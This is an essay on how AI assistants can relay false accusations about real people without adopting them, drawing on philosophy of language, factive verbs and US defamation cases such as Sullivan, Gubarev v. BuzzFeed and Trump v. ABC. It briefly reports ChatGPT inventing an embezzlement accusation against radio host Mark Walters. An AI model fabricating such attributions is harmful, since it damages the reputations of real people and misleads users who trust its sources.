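# How AI assistants should relay newsworthy but false claims about real people

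## How a true report can carry a false accusation

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that reaches someone else and harms the person's reputation. When a public figure defames someone in front of a large audience, the accusation is itself news, even though it is false. Newspapers and broadcasters have spent decades working out how to report such accusations without making the accusation themselves. AI assistants now face the same problem whenever a user asks what a politician said about someone.

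Suppose a governor names a county clerk on television and says the clerk took bribes. A state inquiry finds no evidence for the charge. Weeks later, a user asks an AI assistant what the governor said about the clerk. A good answer could be as short as this: "In a television interview on March 3, the governor said that the clerk took bribes. A state inquiry has since found no evidence of that."

Those two sentences contain four things that can be right or wrong independently: the speaker (the governor), the act of speaking (an interview, on a certain date), the content (that the clerk took bribes) and a status note, which tells the user whether the claim is refuted, unproven, disputed or confirmed. The speaker and the act together make up the attribution. A recording of the interview proves the attribution but doesn't show whether the clerk took bribes. The status note needs its own source,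 here the inquiry, and as much care as the rest. "Found no evidence" means that the charge is unproven. An assistant that reports this as "the governor lied" has accused the governor of knowing the charge was false, which the inquiry did not establish.

### Reporting a claim and asserting it

"The governor said that the clerk took bribes" is true if the governor said it, even if the clerk took no bribes. This relies on the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of an utterance and its force, meaning what the speaker does with the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* illustrates the distinction with the sentence "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who asserts this asserts the whole conditional and leaves open whether it is raining. Similarly, someone who reports the governor's statement does not thereby assert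 that the clerk took bribes. They can add "and the governor was wrong" without contradicting themselves, which would be impossible if they had asserted the accusation.

Developers give their assistants rules about honesty and harm, and a small difference in wording decides whether an assistant may report the governor's accusation. A rule against asserting falsehoods permits the report, because the assistant asserts only that the governor made the accusation. A rule against conveying harmful falsehoods forbids it, because the user still reads that the clerk took bribes, which could ruin the clerk. But that rule also forbids statements nobody wants to forbid, such as "The governor was wrong to say that the clerk took bribes" or a report of the clerk's own denial, because they put the same harmful content in front of the user.

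One could try to rescue the broader rule by taking "convey" to mean "leave the user believing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the philosopher J. L. Austin separated what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting or warning, from what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as convincing or frightening. Convincing depends on the hearer's reaction. On this reading, the ban applies to the report only if users come away thinking that the clerk took bribes, and we can't determine that from the report's grammar without testing it on readers.

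A rule about assertion alone has the opposite weakness, because people communicate a lot that they never assert. H. Paul Grice, another philosopher of language, called this implicature. In a standard example, A asks where John spends the summer and B answers, "Somewhere in Canada." A infers that B doesn't know where in Canada, since a cooperative speaker would have been as informative as the question required. Suppose the assistant answers only, "The governor said that the clerk took bribes." A user who assumes the assistant is being cooperative may well infer that nothing important counts against the charge. The answer would then give a false impression even though it is accurate. The status note prevents that inference, so there is good reason to include it even though the user asked only what the governor said.

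### How wording turns a report into adoption

Adoption means presenting another person's claim as true, openly or by choice of words. "The clerk took bribes" does this openly, while "The governor revealed that the clerk took bribes" does it through the word "revealed," which is easier to miss.

Linguists call verbs like "reveal" and "know" factive because a speaker who uses one normally takes the claim that follows for granted. The usual test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether it still implies the claim. "The governor did not reveal that the clerk took bribes" still suggests that the clerk took bribes, while "The governor did not say that the clerk took bribes" does not. Questions matter especially for assistants because users choose the wording. If a user asks "When did the governor reveal that the clerk took bribes?", an assistant that replies with only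 a date has accepted the accusation.

The evidence suggests that giving an assistant a list of forbidden verbs would not be enough. Linguists traditionally class "reveal" as factive and "say" as nonfactive, with "admit" among the verbs that can go either way. Degen and Tonhauser's *Are there factive predicates?* reports six experiments on 20 verbs and phrases of this sort, which gave little support to a sharp line between the classes. One can also write that doctors "falsely informed" a family of something, although some linguists had held that "inform" guarantees the truth of what follows it. How far a verb commits the speaker to a claim is a matter of degree and depends on context, so a filter that matched words would miss some problem sentences and flag some harmless ones.

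*Verbs to avoid for attribution*, a journalism textbook page from Oxford University Press, warns that "admitted" implies a concession or a confession and that "claimed" casts doubt on the speaker. It recommends "said" as almost always appropriate. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue* also prefers "said", though it allows that "claimed" may suit a statement that is unverified or possibly false. By that standard, "claimed" would be defensible for the governor. "Said" with a status note still seems better, because the note gives the user the grounds for a doubt that "claimed" only hints at.

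An assistant can also drop the attribution partway through an answer. It may begin "The governor said that the clerk took bribes" and continue, two sentences later, "The bribes came from road contractors," now stating the bribery as fact in its own voice. The U.S. Supreme Court described a dispute over a similar omission in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Police had arrested a distributor of nudist magazines and seized his stock, and he sued a radio station because two of its newscasts left out that the material was only "reportedly" or "allegedly" obscene. He won a judgment but lost it on appeal.

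The same fault is easy to commit in a headline, because "Clerk took bribes" is shorter than any accurate version. Assistants in effect write headlines when they title a summary or open a long answer with a one-line verdict, and a user who reads only that line misses the qualification below it.

Cutting a speaker's qualification can change the claim. The law professor Alan Dershowitz sued CNN over its coverage of an answer he gave at President Trump's 2020 impeachment trial. Bomboy (2026) recounts in *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press* that Dershowitz argued CNN had edited out part of the answer and then falsely reported that he had told the Senate bribery and extortion were not impeachable. CNN replied that it had aired the full video, and the courts ruled for CNN because Dershowitz had no evidence that its commentators doubted their account of his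 words.

### Relay, error and fabrication

An answer about the clerk can contain a falsehood for different reasons. The assistant may accurately report a false claim by the governor, and anyone can check the report against the recording. It may make an error of its own, such as writing "A grand jury indicted the clerk" when no grand jury did. Or it may fabricate an attribution, writing "The governor said that the clerk embezzled election funds" when the governor said no such thing. A user cannot tell a fabricated attribution from an honest report by reading it, and the governor's name makes the accusation more believable than it would be without a source.

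*AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* (Vu, 2025) describes a summary in which OpenAI's ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters had no involvement in the lawsuit, so there was no accusation to relay, and rules for relaying accusations would not have helped him.

A fabricated attribution can also injure the person who supposedly spoke. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.*, a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that he said a journalist had invented. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that an invented quotation can damage the speaker in two ways. It may attribute a false statement of fact to the speaker, as when an official is quoted admitting to a conviction that never happened. It may also make the speaker look bad for having said such a thing, whether or not the thing is true. The Court's example was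 John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made it up, it could have harmed Lennon's reputation regardless of whether the comparison was accurate. Similarly, falsely quoting the governor as accusing the clerk of embezzlement wrongs the clerk and may also wrong the governor, who now appears to make such accusations carelessly.

The justices in the same decision looked for a material change in meaning, not just altered words, and that standard is usable for paraphrase. "The governor said the clerk took bribes" is a fair report if the governor said that the clerk "pocketed kickbacks", but not if the governor only called for an investigation into whether the clerk took bribes. Quotation marks call for more care because readers take the words inside them as verbatim, and even an exact quotation can mislead out of context.

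### What the accused person must prove

Defamation law in the United States varies by state, but according to Vu, the states commonly require a false, defamatory and unprivileged publication that tends to injure or causes specific loss, and that the defendant made with some degree of fault. In law, a statement can be "published" without appearing in the press. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that sending an AI answer to a single user is enough. "Unprivileged" means that the law gives the statement no special protection, such as the protection for testimony in court. A statement with minor errors is not legally false if the substance of the charge is true. The Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation Privileges and Defenses* cites a case in which a court found it substantially true to say that a boxer had tested positive for cocaine, when the drug was actually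 marijuana.

Bribery is a crime, so the governor's words clearly could harm the clerk. The assistant may not be safe in repeating them, even though its own sentence, "the governor said that p", is true. Under the republication rule, courts generally treat a person who repeats a defamatory charge as if they had made it.

The remaining question is fault, which depends heavily on who was accused. The modern law begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). In March 1960 the newspaper ran a full-page advertisement in support of Martin Luther King Jr. that described police action against protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. Among its errors, the advertisement said that King had been arrested seven times, when the number was four, and that the students' dining hall had been padlocked, when it had not. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police,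 sued, although the advertisement did not name him. A jury awarded him $500,000, a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute.

The justices reversed unanimously. They reasoned that if critics of officials must guarantee every fact or face damages on that scale, people will hold back even true criticism that they believe, for fear of having to prove it in court. A public official can therefore recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded in *Masson* that the phrase is a poor label, because it has nothing to do with spite.

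The U.S. Supreme Court clarified what counts as reckless in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), whose facts resemble those of the governor and the clerk. A candidate for office in Louisiana read out on television another man's statement that money had passed from a union boss to a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson. The charge was false. The candidate had not checked it with people at the union who might have known, and he wrongly thought that he bore no responsibility because he was only quoting. The Court still ruled for him. It held that recklessness requires evidence that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement, and that failure to investigate does not show such doubts by itself. But a defendant cannot win just by professing good faith, because a jury may disbelieve one who invented the story or had obvious reasons to distrust the source.

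This test can penalize an assistant for an honest answer. The candidate escaped liability because nothing showed that he doubted the charge, but the assistant's answer shows doubt openly in the sentence about the inquiry. If the law treats the relay as the assistant's own accusation, that sentence becomes evidence of serious doubts, and a speaker who never looked for the inquiry is legally safer than one who found it and told the user. The justices acknowledged the objection that their test "puts a premium on ignorance" and accepted that drawback for the sake of open debate. They were thinking of speakers who vouch for a charge, and their reasoning fits poorly when a speaker reports a charge but declines to vouch for it.

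Private individuals can win defamation suits more easily. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer whom a magazine falsely called a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter". In *Gertz*, the U.S. Supreme Court let states set a lower standard for private plaintiffs, such as negligence, as long as they don't impose liability without fault. Officials and public figures must still prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Public figures are people of general fame or people who have thrust themselves into a particular controversy. The test for a public official, restated in *St. Amant*, is "substantial responsibility for or control over the conduct of governmental affairs". An elected clerk who runs the county's elections probably meets that test, but a junior clerk at the records counter probably does not. The governor's attack alone would not make the junior clerk a public figure either, since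 *Gertz* treats involuntary public figures as exceedingly rare.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026) that the actual malice standard for public figures has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. They were dissenting from the Court's decision on June 29, 2026 not to reconsider *Sullivan*, which left the standard in place. The Court had also declined to reconsider *Sullivan* in March 2025, according to Axios' *Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to landmark press freedom case* (2025).

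*Sullivan* and *Gertz* also name the two interests that any answer about the clerk must serve. One is the public's interest in what powerful people allege. Voters learn something about their governor when they hear that he or she accused a clerk without evidence, and they can hear it only if somebody repeats the accusation. An assistant that refused to answer would shield the governor's conduct along with the clerk's name. The other is the clerk's interest in a reputation, which *Gertz*, quoting an earlier opinion, ties to "the essential dignity and worth of every human being". The clerk, unlike the governor, probably cannot call a press conference to respond. Even people who can reply seldom undo the damage, the justices added in a footnote, because the truth rarely catches up with a lie. A status note has an advantage over most corrections because it reaches the same reader in the same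 answer as the accusation.

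## Why repeating an accusation is risky, and the exception for official records

Anyone who repeats the governor's accusation takes on much of the governor's legal risk. Under the republication rule in section 578 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, a person who repeats defamatory matter "is subject to liability as if he had originally published it" (reprinted in a Yale Law Tech handout, 2021). A federal appeals court said much the same in *Lee v. Dong-A Ilbo* (1988), quoted on a law firm's page, Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Republication By Spreading Rumors or Reporting What Others Have Said*.

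Without the rule, a newspaper that wanted to ruin the clerk could find one hostile neighbor, print "A neighbor says that the clerk takes bribes" and never lose a lawsuit, because the sentence would be true. The clerk would be worse off than if the neighbor had only gossiped, since the newspaper reaches far more people. The rule can still look unfair, because it applies even to an accurate report of what someone said. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* quotes the usual maxim: "Tale bearers are as bad as the tale makers." Newspapers are even liable for defamatory letters to the editor and advertisements that they print, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Republication in the Internet age*.

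### Why "allegedly" does not protect the speaker

Attributing an accusation to its source doesn't shift the liability to that source. The Digital Media Law Project warns that writers don't protect themselves by calling a politician "allegedly" a drug dealer, or by reporting that a neighbor said so, because readers may assume the writer knows more facts than the ones reported.

Even openly doubting an accusation may not protect a publisher that repeats it. The Volokh Conspiracy describes *Martin v. Wilson Publishing Co.* (1985), in which a Rhode Island newspaper reported a rumor that a local developer had committed arson. The paper added that some residents were stretching the facts to connect him with the fires and that fire officials suspected local kids. The court held that the report could still be defamatory. The Media Law Resource Center imagines a news story that quotes an accusation,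 includes the accused man's denial and tells readers that the charge is unverified. Good journalism would call for publishing that story, but doing so would break the republication rule.

Virginia Defamation Lawyer gives a less strict rule, under which liability for passing on gossip depends largely on how far the speaker adopts the statement. That would make "the governor said" safer than "the governor revealed." Section 559 of the Restatement also leaves some room, because it defines a defamatory communication as one that tends to lower a person in the community's estimation. A user who learns in the same answer that an inquiry found no evidence against the clerk may think no less of the clerk. A status note that cites an official finding is stronger than the competing opinions about the fires, which were all the Rhode Island paper could offer.

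A bookshop that sells a libelous biography helps to spread the libel, but the law treats it more leniently. Under section 581 of the Restatement, someone who "only delivers or transmits" another person's defamatory matter is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it is defamatory. They have reason to know if they have information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer it. Booksellers can't read everything they sell, and they have no part in the wording. If the clerk sends the shop the inquiry's report, however, the shop probably has reason to know. An assistant resembles the bookshop when it displays a link to an article, but it is hard to say that it "only" transmits when it writes its own paragraph about the clerk.

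Two narrower protections also fit assistants badly. Some states protect publishers who rerun a story from a reputable news agency. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the publisher must not have known that the story was false, the story must give no reason for doubt on its face, and the publisher must not substantially alter it. The last condition is a problem for assistants, which usually rewrite what they retrieve. Section 602 of the Restatement protects people who pass on a rumor as a rumor, even if they don't believe it, when their relationship with the listener makes it reasonable. One illustration is a father who tells his daughter that her fiancé is rumored to be an embezzler. An assistant that answers anyone who asks has no such relationship with its users.

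### Which proceedings and records qualify

If a witness lies at the clerk's trial, voters who want to judge the trial need to know what the witness said. The fair report privilege serves that need by protecting fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings and records, even when those accounts repeat false statements. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that in many states the privilege is absolute, so it protects even a reporter who knows the testimony is probably false.

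Under the actual malice test, an assistant that adds a status note about contrary evidence also supplies evidence of its own doubts. Where an absolute privilege applies, those doubts don't make it liable, so it can mention the inquiry without weakening its legal position. The note must still be accurate, because the privilege doesn't cover libels that the reporter adds.

The Digital Media Law Project lists three usual conditions for the exception: the source is an official public document or an official's statement on a matter of public concern, the report attributes the information to that source, and the report portrays it fairly and accurately. Trial testimony, a council member's speech at a council meeting and the facts in a final police report would probably qualify. A draft government report, gossip on the courthouse steps and an official's offhand remark in private probably would not.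 Statements that officials make partly outside their duties and records that the public can't easily obtain fall in between.

By these standards, the final report of the inquiry into the clerk almost certainly qualifies, and so would a speech by the governor to the legislature. The television interview is less certain. The governor is a public official speaking about public business, but an interview isn't an official proceeding, and a court might treat it as ordinary politics. If it did, the assistant would have to rely on neutral reportage, a contested protection for reports of newsworthy accusations made outside official proceedings.

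States disagree most about secret proceedings. In a June 2018 order in *Gubarev v. BuzzFeed, Inc.*, Judge Ursula Ungaro of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida compared the laws of Florida and New York. Florida follows the common law, which generally protects only reports of proceedings open to the public, and its privilege is qualified, meaning that a speaker can lose it. New York's privilege is absolute and comes from a statute, section 74 of its Civil Rights Law. New York courts have applied it to confidential investigations, including a district attorney's inquiry, a federal audit and a United Nations investigation of employee misconduct. A report qualifies if it describes something officials did within their authority.

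New York's privilege can even cover a report about a sealed court file in Florida. The federal appeals court for Florida ruled this way in a suit over a Gizmodo story, according to MediaLawLetter's *Eleventh Circuit Decides New York’s Fair Report Privilege Protects Gizmodo Report* (2021). The plaintiff, Trump adviser Jason Miller, had sought $100 million, according to Courthouse News' *Trump Adviser Can’t Sue Over Abortion Pill Story, Panel Rules*.

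Judge Ungaro chose New York law in *Gubarev* largely because that was where BuzzFeed made the decision to publish. It isn't obvious how that reasoning applies to an assistant, which answers users in every state and composes each answer without an editor deciding whether to publish it. A developer that wants one rule for all users would be safer planning for the narrower privilege.

Even New York requires an official proceeding to be under way when the report appears. If a rival of the clerk sends a letter of complaint to the police and the police do nothing with it, the letter is still only a private accusation. New York's highest court also said in *Williams v. Williams* (1969) that the legislature never meant the statute to protect people who bring a malicious lawsuit full of false charges and then publicize those charges.

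### Naming the record and describing it accurately

The ordinary reader must be able to tell from the publication itself that it reports on a proceeding. Otherwise the reader will take the accusation as the writer's own finding. "The clerk took $20,000 from a road contractor" fails this requirement even if every word comes from an indictment.

A link can supply the attribution. Judge Ungaro followed the Nevada Supreme Court's decision in *Adelson v. Harris* (2017), which treated a conspicuous hyperlink as the modern equivalent of a footnote. BuzzFeed's link met the standard because it was in the body of the article, was as large as the text around it, and was the only blue text in its paragraph. An assistant's source links might also count as attribution if they are as visible and lead to an account of the proceeding. But someone who hears the answer read aloud can't see the links, so it's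 safer to name the record in the sentence.

Judges allow some imprecision in how a report describes a proceeding. New York courts ask whether the report is "substantially accurate" and don't parse its language "with a lexicographer's precision." A summary can leave things out and replace legal terms with plain ones, but it loses the privilege if it makes the accused person's conduct sound worse than the proceeding did. In *Karedes v. Ackerley Group* (2005), the federal appeals court in New York denied the privilege to a report that said a golf course manager had caused a town to pay more than $170,000 that another entity should have paid. An auditor had explained at the public meeting that the bills were probably the town's own and that the vendors had printed the wrong name on them.

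A report can also lose this protection by quoting selectively. The Digital Media Law Project gives the example of a witness who testifies that she saw the defendant rob a store, then corrects herself thirty minutes later and says she didn't. A report that quotes only the first statement is probably unprotected, even though the quotation is exact. Courts are more lenient toward an honest mistake in condensing a long document than toward quotations that seem chosen to make someone look bad. That distinction is hard to apply to an AI assistant, which may produce a one-sided summary that nobody intended.

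### Gubarev v. BuzzFeed: copying a document that officials were examining

On January 10, 2017, BuzzFeed published 35 pages of memos on Donald Trump's alleged ties to Russia. Christopher Steele, a former British official, had written them as paid research for Trump's political opponents. The last memo alleged that companies belonging to Aleksej Gubarev, a technology entrepreneur, had taken part in hacking Democratic Party leaders. Gubarev said this was false and sued BuzzFeed. BuzzFeed had told readers that the memos were unverified and contained clear errors, but it had not investigated the claims about Gubarev or contacted him.

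BuzzFeed's defense depended on what officials had done with the dossier. Its article linked to a CNN report that the FBI was investigating the dossier's allegations and that intelligence chiefs had briefed President Obama and President-elect Trump on them. In June 2018 Judge Ungaro ruled that such an investigation and briefings would count as official proceedings under New York law, but she left open whether they had happened.

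The evidence later showed that they had, but not whether any official had acted on the claims about Gubarev. The memo containing those claims was dated December 13, 2016, after Senator John McCain had given the FBI the other sixteen memos. In December 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida still ruled for BuzzFeed. Judge Ungaro reasoned that other parts of the same memo were protected because they concerned matters the FBI was investigating, and that this protection extended to the rest. She wrote that if BuzzFeed had to match each allegation to a separate official act, it would have to investigate the government's investigation before publishing anything.

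She also found the article "fair and true" because BuzzFeed had reproduced the dossier without restating it. Courts had examined statements line by line in *Karedes* and similar cases, but she distinguished those cases because the speakers had summarized proceedings in their own words. *Gubarev* is therefore less reassuring for an assistant than its outcome suggests, since an assistant asked about the dossier would normally summarize it, and a court would examine that summary more closely.

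Gubarev's lawyers stressed that the judge had not found the allegations true, only that BuzzFeed had a privilege to publish them even if they were false, BuzzFeed News reported. Gubarev appealed. Press groups argued in a brief that New York's privilege covers unverified allegations and investigations closed to the public, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Gubarev v. BuzzFeed*. Gubarev dropped the suit in November 2021, according to Politico's *Russian entrepreneur drops suit against BuzzFeed over Steele dossier* (2021). A New York judge had dismissed a similar suit by three other Russian businessmen that March.

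Gubarev also sued Steele in London. The Associated Press reported that the High Court judge found the passages about Gubarev defamatory and seriously harmful to his reputation, but dismissed the claim because Steele was not responsible for BuzzFeed's publication. Someone can therefore be seriously harmed by a document and still lose lawsuits against both its author and its publisher.

That is a reason for assistants to be more careful than the privilege requires. CNN reported the briefings and the FBI investigation without mentioning Gubarev, and BuzzFeed removed his name from the dossier a few weeks after publishing it. An assistant asked what the dossier alleged about Trump can leave Gubarev out. If the user asks about Gubarev specifically, the assistant can report the allegation, include his denial, and say that the allegation was unverified when BuzzFeed published it.

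### Trump v. ABC: paraphrasing a verdict

In May 2023 a New York jury found that Donald Trump had sexually abused and defamed the writer E. Jean Carroll. It also found that he had not "raped" her under the definition then in New York's Penal Law, which required penetration with a penis. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, later wrote that this definition was far narrower than ordinary usage and that the jury had found that Trump raped Carroll in the common sense of the word.

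On March 10, 2024, the ABC anchor George Stephanopoulos said ten times in a roughly ten-minute interview that Trump had been "found liable for rape." He attributed the finding to "judges and two separate juries." Near the end, a newspaper headline about Judge Kaplan's view appeared on screen for roughly ten seconds. Trump sued for defamation. ABC asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the statements were substantially true and that Florida's fair report privilege protected them.

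In *Trump v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc.* (2024), Chief Judge Cecilia Altonaga of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to dismiss the defamation suit. She reasoned that other courts had found it substantially true to call forced sexual contact "rape" in an account of the events themselves, but Stephanopoulos was purporting to describe a verdict, and the jury had answered "No" to the question about rape. Florida's fair report privilege requires only that a report be "substantially correct", and reporters need not use technically precise language or add facts that favor the plaintiff. But they lose the privilege if leaving out important context makes the report misleading, and they must prove that the privilege applies.

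ABC's best argument was that Judge Kaplan had said much the same thing as its anchor, but the broadcast barely mentioned him and did not explain why his description differed from the jury's answer. Judge Altonaga indicated that the statement would have been substantially true if ABC had presented the jury's "No" together with Judge Kaplan's later findings. An accurate report in March 2024 could have fitted into two sentences: "A jury found Trump liable for sexually abusing Carroll, but not for rape as New York's Penal Law defined it. The trial judge later wrote that the conduct the jury found was rape in the ordinary sense of the word." An assistant that shortened this to "found liable for rape" would, like ABC, fail to explain how the jury's answer differed from the judge's description.

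The ruling only allowed Trump's suit against ABC to go forward and did not decide that ABC had defamed him. Judge Altonaga wrote that a jury might find that the segment gave enough context, or that Trump had failed to prove another part of the claim. She relied partly on a 2021 order that refused to dismiss Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN at a similarly early stage, and CNN later won that case.

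Trump's case was settled before a jury heard it, so an assistant would be wrong to say "A court found that ABC defamed Trump." According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Trump v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc*, the parties signed an agreement on December 13, 2024, about four months before the trial date. ABC agreed to pay $15 million toward Trump's presidential library and $1 million to his lawyers. ABC News also added an editor's note, which Poynter quotes, saying that it and Stephanopoulos "regret statements regarding President Donald J. Trump." The note doesn't identify an error. The Associated Press (2024) called the on-air assertion inaccurate in its report of the settlement, but that was its own description.

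### Whether speakers outside the press can use the privilege

Judge Altonaga described Florida's privilege as protecting news organizations, which leaves an AI company's position there uncertain. New York's section 74 is broader. It bars suits against "any person, firm or corporation" over a fair and true report, and courts applying it have protected people who were not journalists. Judge Ungaro's December order discusses *Greenberg v. Spitzer* (2017), in which a New York court protected some of what Eliot Spitzer, the state's former attorney general, said on television about a pending lawsuit, but not the remarks that went beyond the complaint. The order also cites a 1991 case in which the privilege covered an attorney's statement about a position that clients might take in a lawsuit.

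The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump tried to use fair report privilege* recounts how Trump tried a fair report argument when Carroll sued him. The jury found against him, but the verdict alone doesn't show whether he failed because of who he was or because of what he had said.

The purpose of the privilege supports the broader reading. The Restatement's commentary, which Judge Ungaro quoted, describes the privilege as protecting those who inform the public about events that any member of the public could have attended. An assistant that accurately summarizes a public hearing informs the public as much as a newspaper does. The words "firm or corporation" in section 74 seem to include the assistant's developer, if the law treats the developer as the publisher of the answer.

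### Summarizing a complaint, an indictment and a speech

Suppose a road contractor sues the county clerk, and the complaint alleges that the clerk asked for $20,000 to approve a permit. If a user asks about the lawsuit, an assistant could answer well by saying, "In a complaint filed on May 2, the contractor alleges that the clerk asked for $20,000 to approve a permit. The court has not ruled on the claim." If the assistant writes that the clerk "took" $20,000, it reports a worse act than the complaint alleges, as happened in *Karedes*. The assistant must also get the parties right. In a suit against the county, for example, the clerk might be only a witness. The chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI* named a man who had no part in the lawsuit.

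An indictment is a grand jury's formal accusation, not proof of guilt, and a person can be arrested without one. Courts can tolerate errors about the stage of a case. The Digital Media Law Project cites a Michigan decision that it was substantially true to say a man had been "charged" with sexual assault when police had arrested him but he had not been arraigned. An assistant still has little reason to say "charged" in such a case, since "arrested" is accurate and takes no more words.

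Getting the seriousness of an offense right also matters. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a CNN anchor called former sheriff Joe Arpaio a convicted felon in a 2018 broadcast, although his conviction was for a misdemeanor. The report that followed described the conviction correctly, and the anchor corrected himself within minutes. An assistant may be unable to correct itself after the user closes the conversation.

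The hardest case is an accurate account of an old record. Suppose a grand jury indicted the clerk for bribery in 2024, a trial jury acquitted the clerk in 2025, and an assistant now says only, "A grand jury indicted the clerk for bribery in 2024." None of the decisions above settles whether omitting the acquittal would forfeit the privilege. Florida's rule could support either answer, because reporters need not add favorable facts but must not mislead by omission. Dershowitz's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that federal appeals courts disagree about a related question, whether deliberately omitting exculpatory information is evidence of actual malice. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, which left that question unresolved.

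The omission seems harder to defend in an assistant than in a newspaper. A 2024 article carries its date, so readers know that the case may have changed since, but users assume that an assistant's answer is current. An assistant should therefore look for the outcome before it reports a charge. If it can't find one, it should give the date of its latest information ("As of June 2024, the case had not gone to trial") rather than guess that the case is still pending.

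A senator's speech on the floor of a legislature normally qualifies for the privilege. If the senator repeats the accusation to reporters in the corridor afterward, the privilege may not apply, because section 74 excludes remarks made at the time and place of a proceeding that were not part of it. An assistant therefore needs to know where the senator was speaking, and a video clip or social media quotation often doesn't show that.

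Long speeches are also easy to quote selectively. A senator may accuse the clerk early on and withdraw the accusation half an hour later, and an assistant that has retrieved only the opening of the transcript will miss the withdrawal. The assistant should read the whole speech or tell the user which part it has read. The summary's title needs the same care, since section 74 protects a heading only if it is "a fair and true headnote" of the report. "Senator accuses clerk of taking bribes" would fail that test if the senator had only asked for an audit.

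## Reporting accusations made outside official proceedings

The governor accused the clerk in a television interview, so the privilege for official proceedings may not cover reports of the accusation. The same is true of accusations that politicians make at rallies and on social media. In 1977 a federal appeals court in New York created a separate protection, known as neutral reportage, for reporting such accusations. American courts still disagree about whether it exists.

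### The "paid liars" case

The Second Circuit's *Edwards v. National Audubon Society, Inc.* (1977) grew out of a dispute over the annual Christmas bird count that volunteers carried out for the Society, a conservation group. The totals kept rising, and scientists who supported the insecticide DDT cited them to show that birds were thriving despite its use. The Society thought this misused its data, because more people were counting and they were getting better at it. In April 1972 Robert Arbib, editor of the Society's publication *American Birds*, wrote that any "scientist" who claimed otherwise was either "being paid to lie" or repeating something he knew little about. Arbib named nobody and apparently had no evidence for the charge.

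John Devlin, a nature reporter at the *New York Times*, called Arbib and pressed him for names, arguing that such an indiscriminate attack would hurt people unnecessarily. Arbib consulted Roland Clement, a vice-president of the Society. Clement named the scientists he thought had most persistently misused the data, but warned that he could not call any of them a paid liar. Arbib later testified that he had passed this warning on to Devlin, but Devlin testified that Arbib had not.

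Devlin then tried to reach the five scientists on the list. The three he reached denied the charge, and two of them sent him extensive material about pesticides that did not directly address the bird count. On August 14, 1972, the *Times* printed the accusation, the five names and the denials. Its headline, "Pesticide Spokesmen Accused Of 'Lying' on Higher Bird Count," presented the charge as an accusation.

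Three of the scientists sued. The trial judge told the jury it could find actual malice if Devlin seriously doubted that the scientists were paid liars, even if he was sure he was reporting Arbib's charge faithfully. The jury cleared Arbib but awarded the scientists $61,000 in total against the *Times* and Clement.

The appeals court threw out both judgments. Chief Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that the First Amendment protects "accurate and disinterested reporting" of a serious accusation against a public figure if it comes from "a responsible, prominent organization," whatever the reporter privately thinks, because "what is newsworthy about such accusations is that they were made." A reporter keeps this protection despite small inaccuracies if he reasonably and honestly believes he has conveyed the charge correctly, but not if he endorses the charge or distorts it to launch his own attack.

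Kaufman added that the *Times* would have won even without the new privilege, because people who quarrel in public deny charges so routinely that a denial gives a reporter little reason to think a charge is false. Because of this second ground, some courts have treated everything he wrote about neutral reportage as a nonbinding side remark.

The Digital Media Law Project reduces the decision to four conditions:

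- a responsible, prominent person or organization makes the charge;
- the charge is serious and concerns a matter of public interest;
- the target is a public figure or organization;
- the report is accurate and disinterested.

*The Right to Republish Libel* (McCraw, 1992) adds that the controversy must have existed before the report. The governor's charge against an elected clerk meets most of these conditions, but the word "responsible" is hard to apply, because someone can hold a responsible office and still act irresponsibly by accusing people without evidence.

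### Why a reporter who doubts is worse off

The actual malice test penalizes reporters for openly doubting an accusation they relay, and neutral reportage removes that penalty. Sosner and Freeman (2018), in *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine*, imagine a political correspondent who hears two senators accuse each other of serious misconduct and believes neither. The exchange is plainly news, but if the correspondent adds that no evidence supports either accusation, the senators can use that sentence in a libel suit.

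Devlin faced a similar problem. Both sides agreed that the *Times* could have printed the charge without risk if he had never telephoned the scientists. The scientists argued that once he had heard their denials, he had to investigate the whole matter or publish nothing. Kaufman remarked that they apparently thought a little caution was worse than none.

The reasons to doubt an accusation can also make it worth reporting. The California Supreme Court's *Khawar v. Globe Internat., Inc* (1998) describes, without adopting, the theory that the public learns something about the target if an accusation is true and about the accuser if it is false. Voters can judge the governor for making a false accusation only if the report also tells them about the inquiry.

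The threat of a lawsuit can stop a publisher from running a story even when it expects to win. In *Barry v. Time, Inc.* (1984), which Sosner and Freeman quote, a federal judge in California observed that a long and costly inquiry into what a publisher believed itself deters publication. Where neutral reportage applies, the publisher's belief doesn't matter, so a judge can often end the case before trial by comparing the report with the accusation.

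### How American courts have received the doctrine

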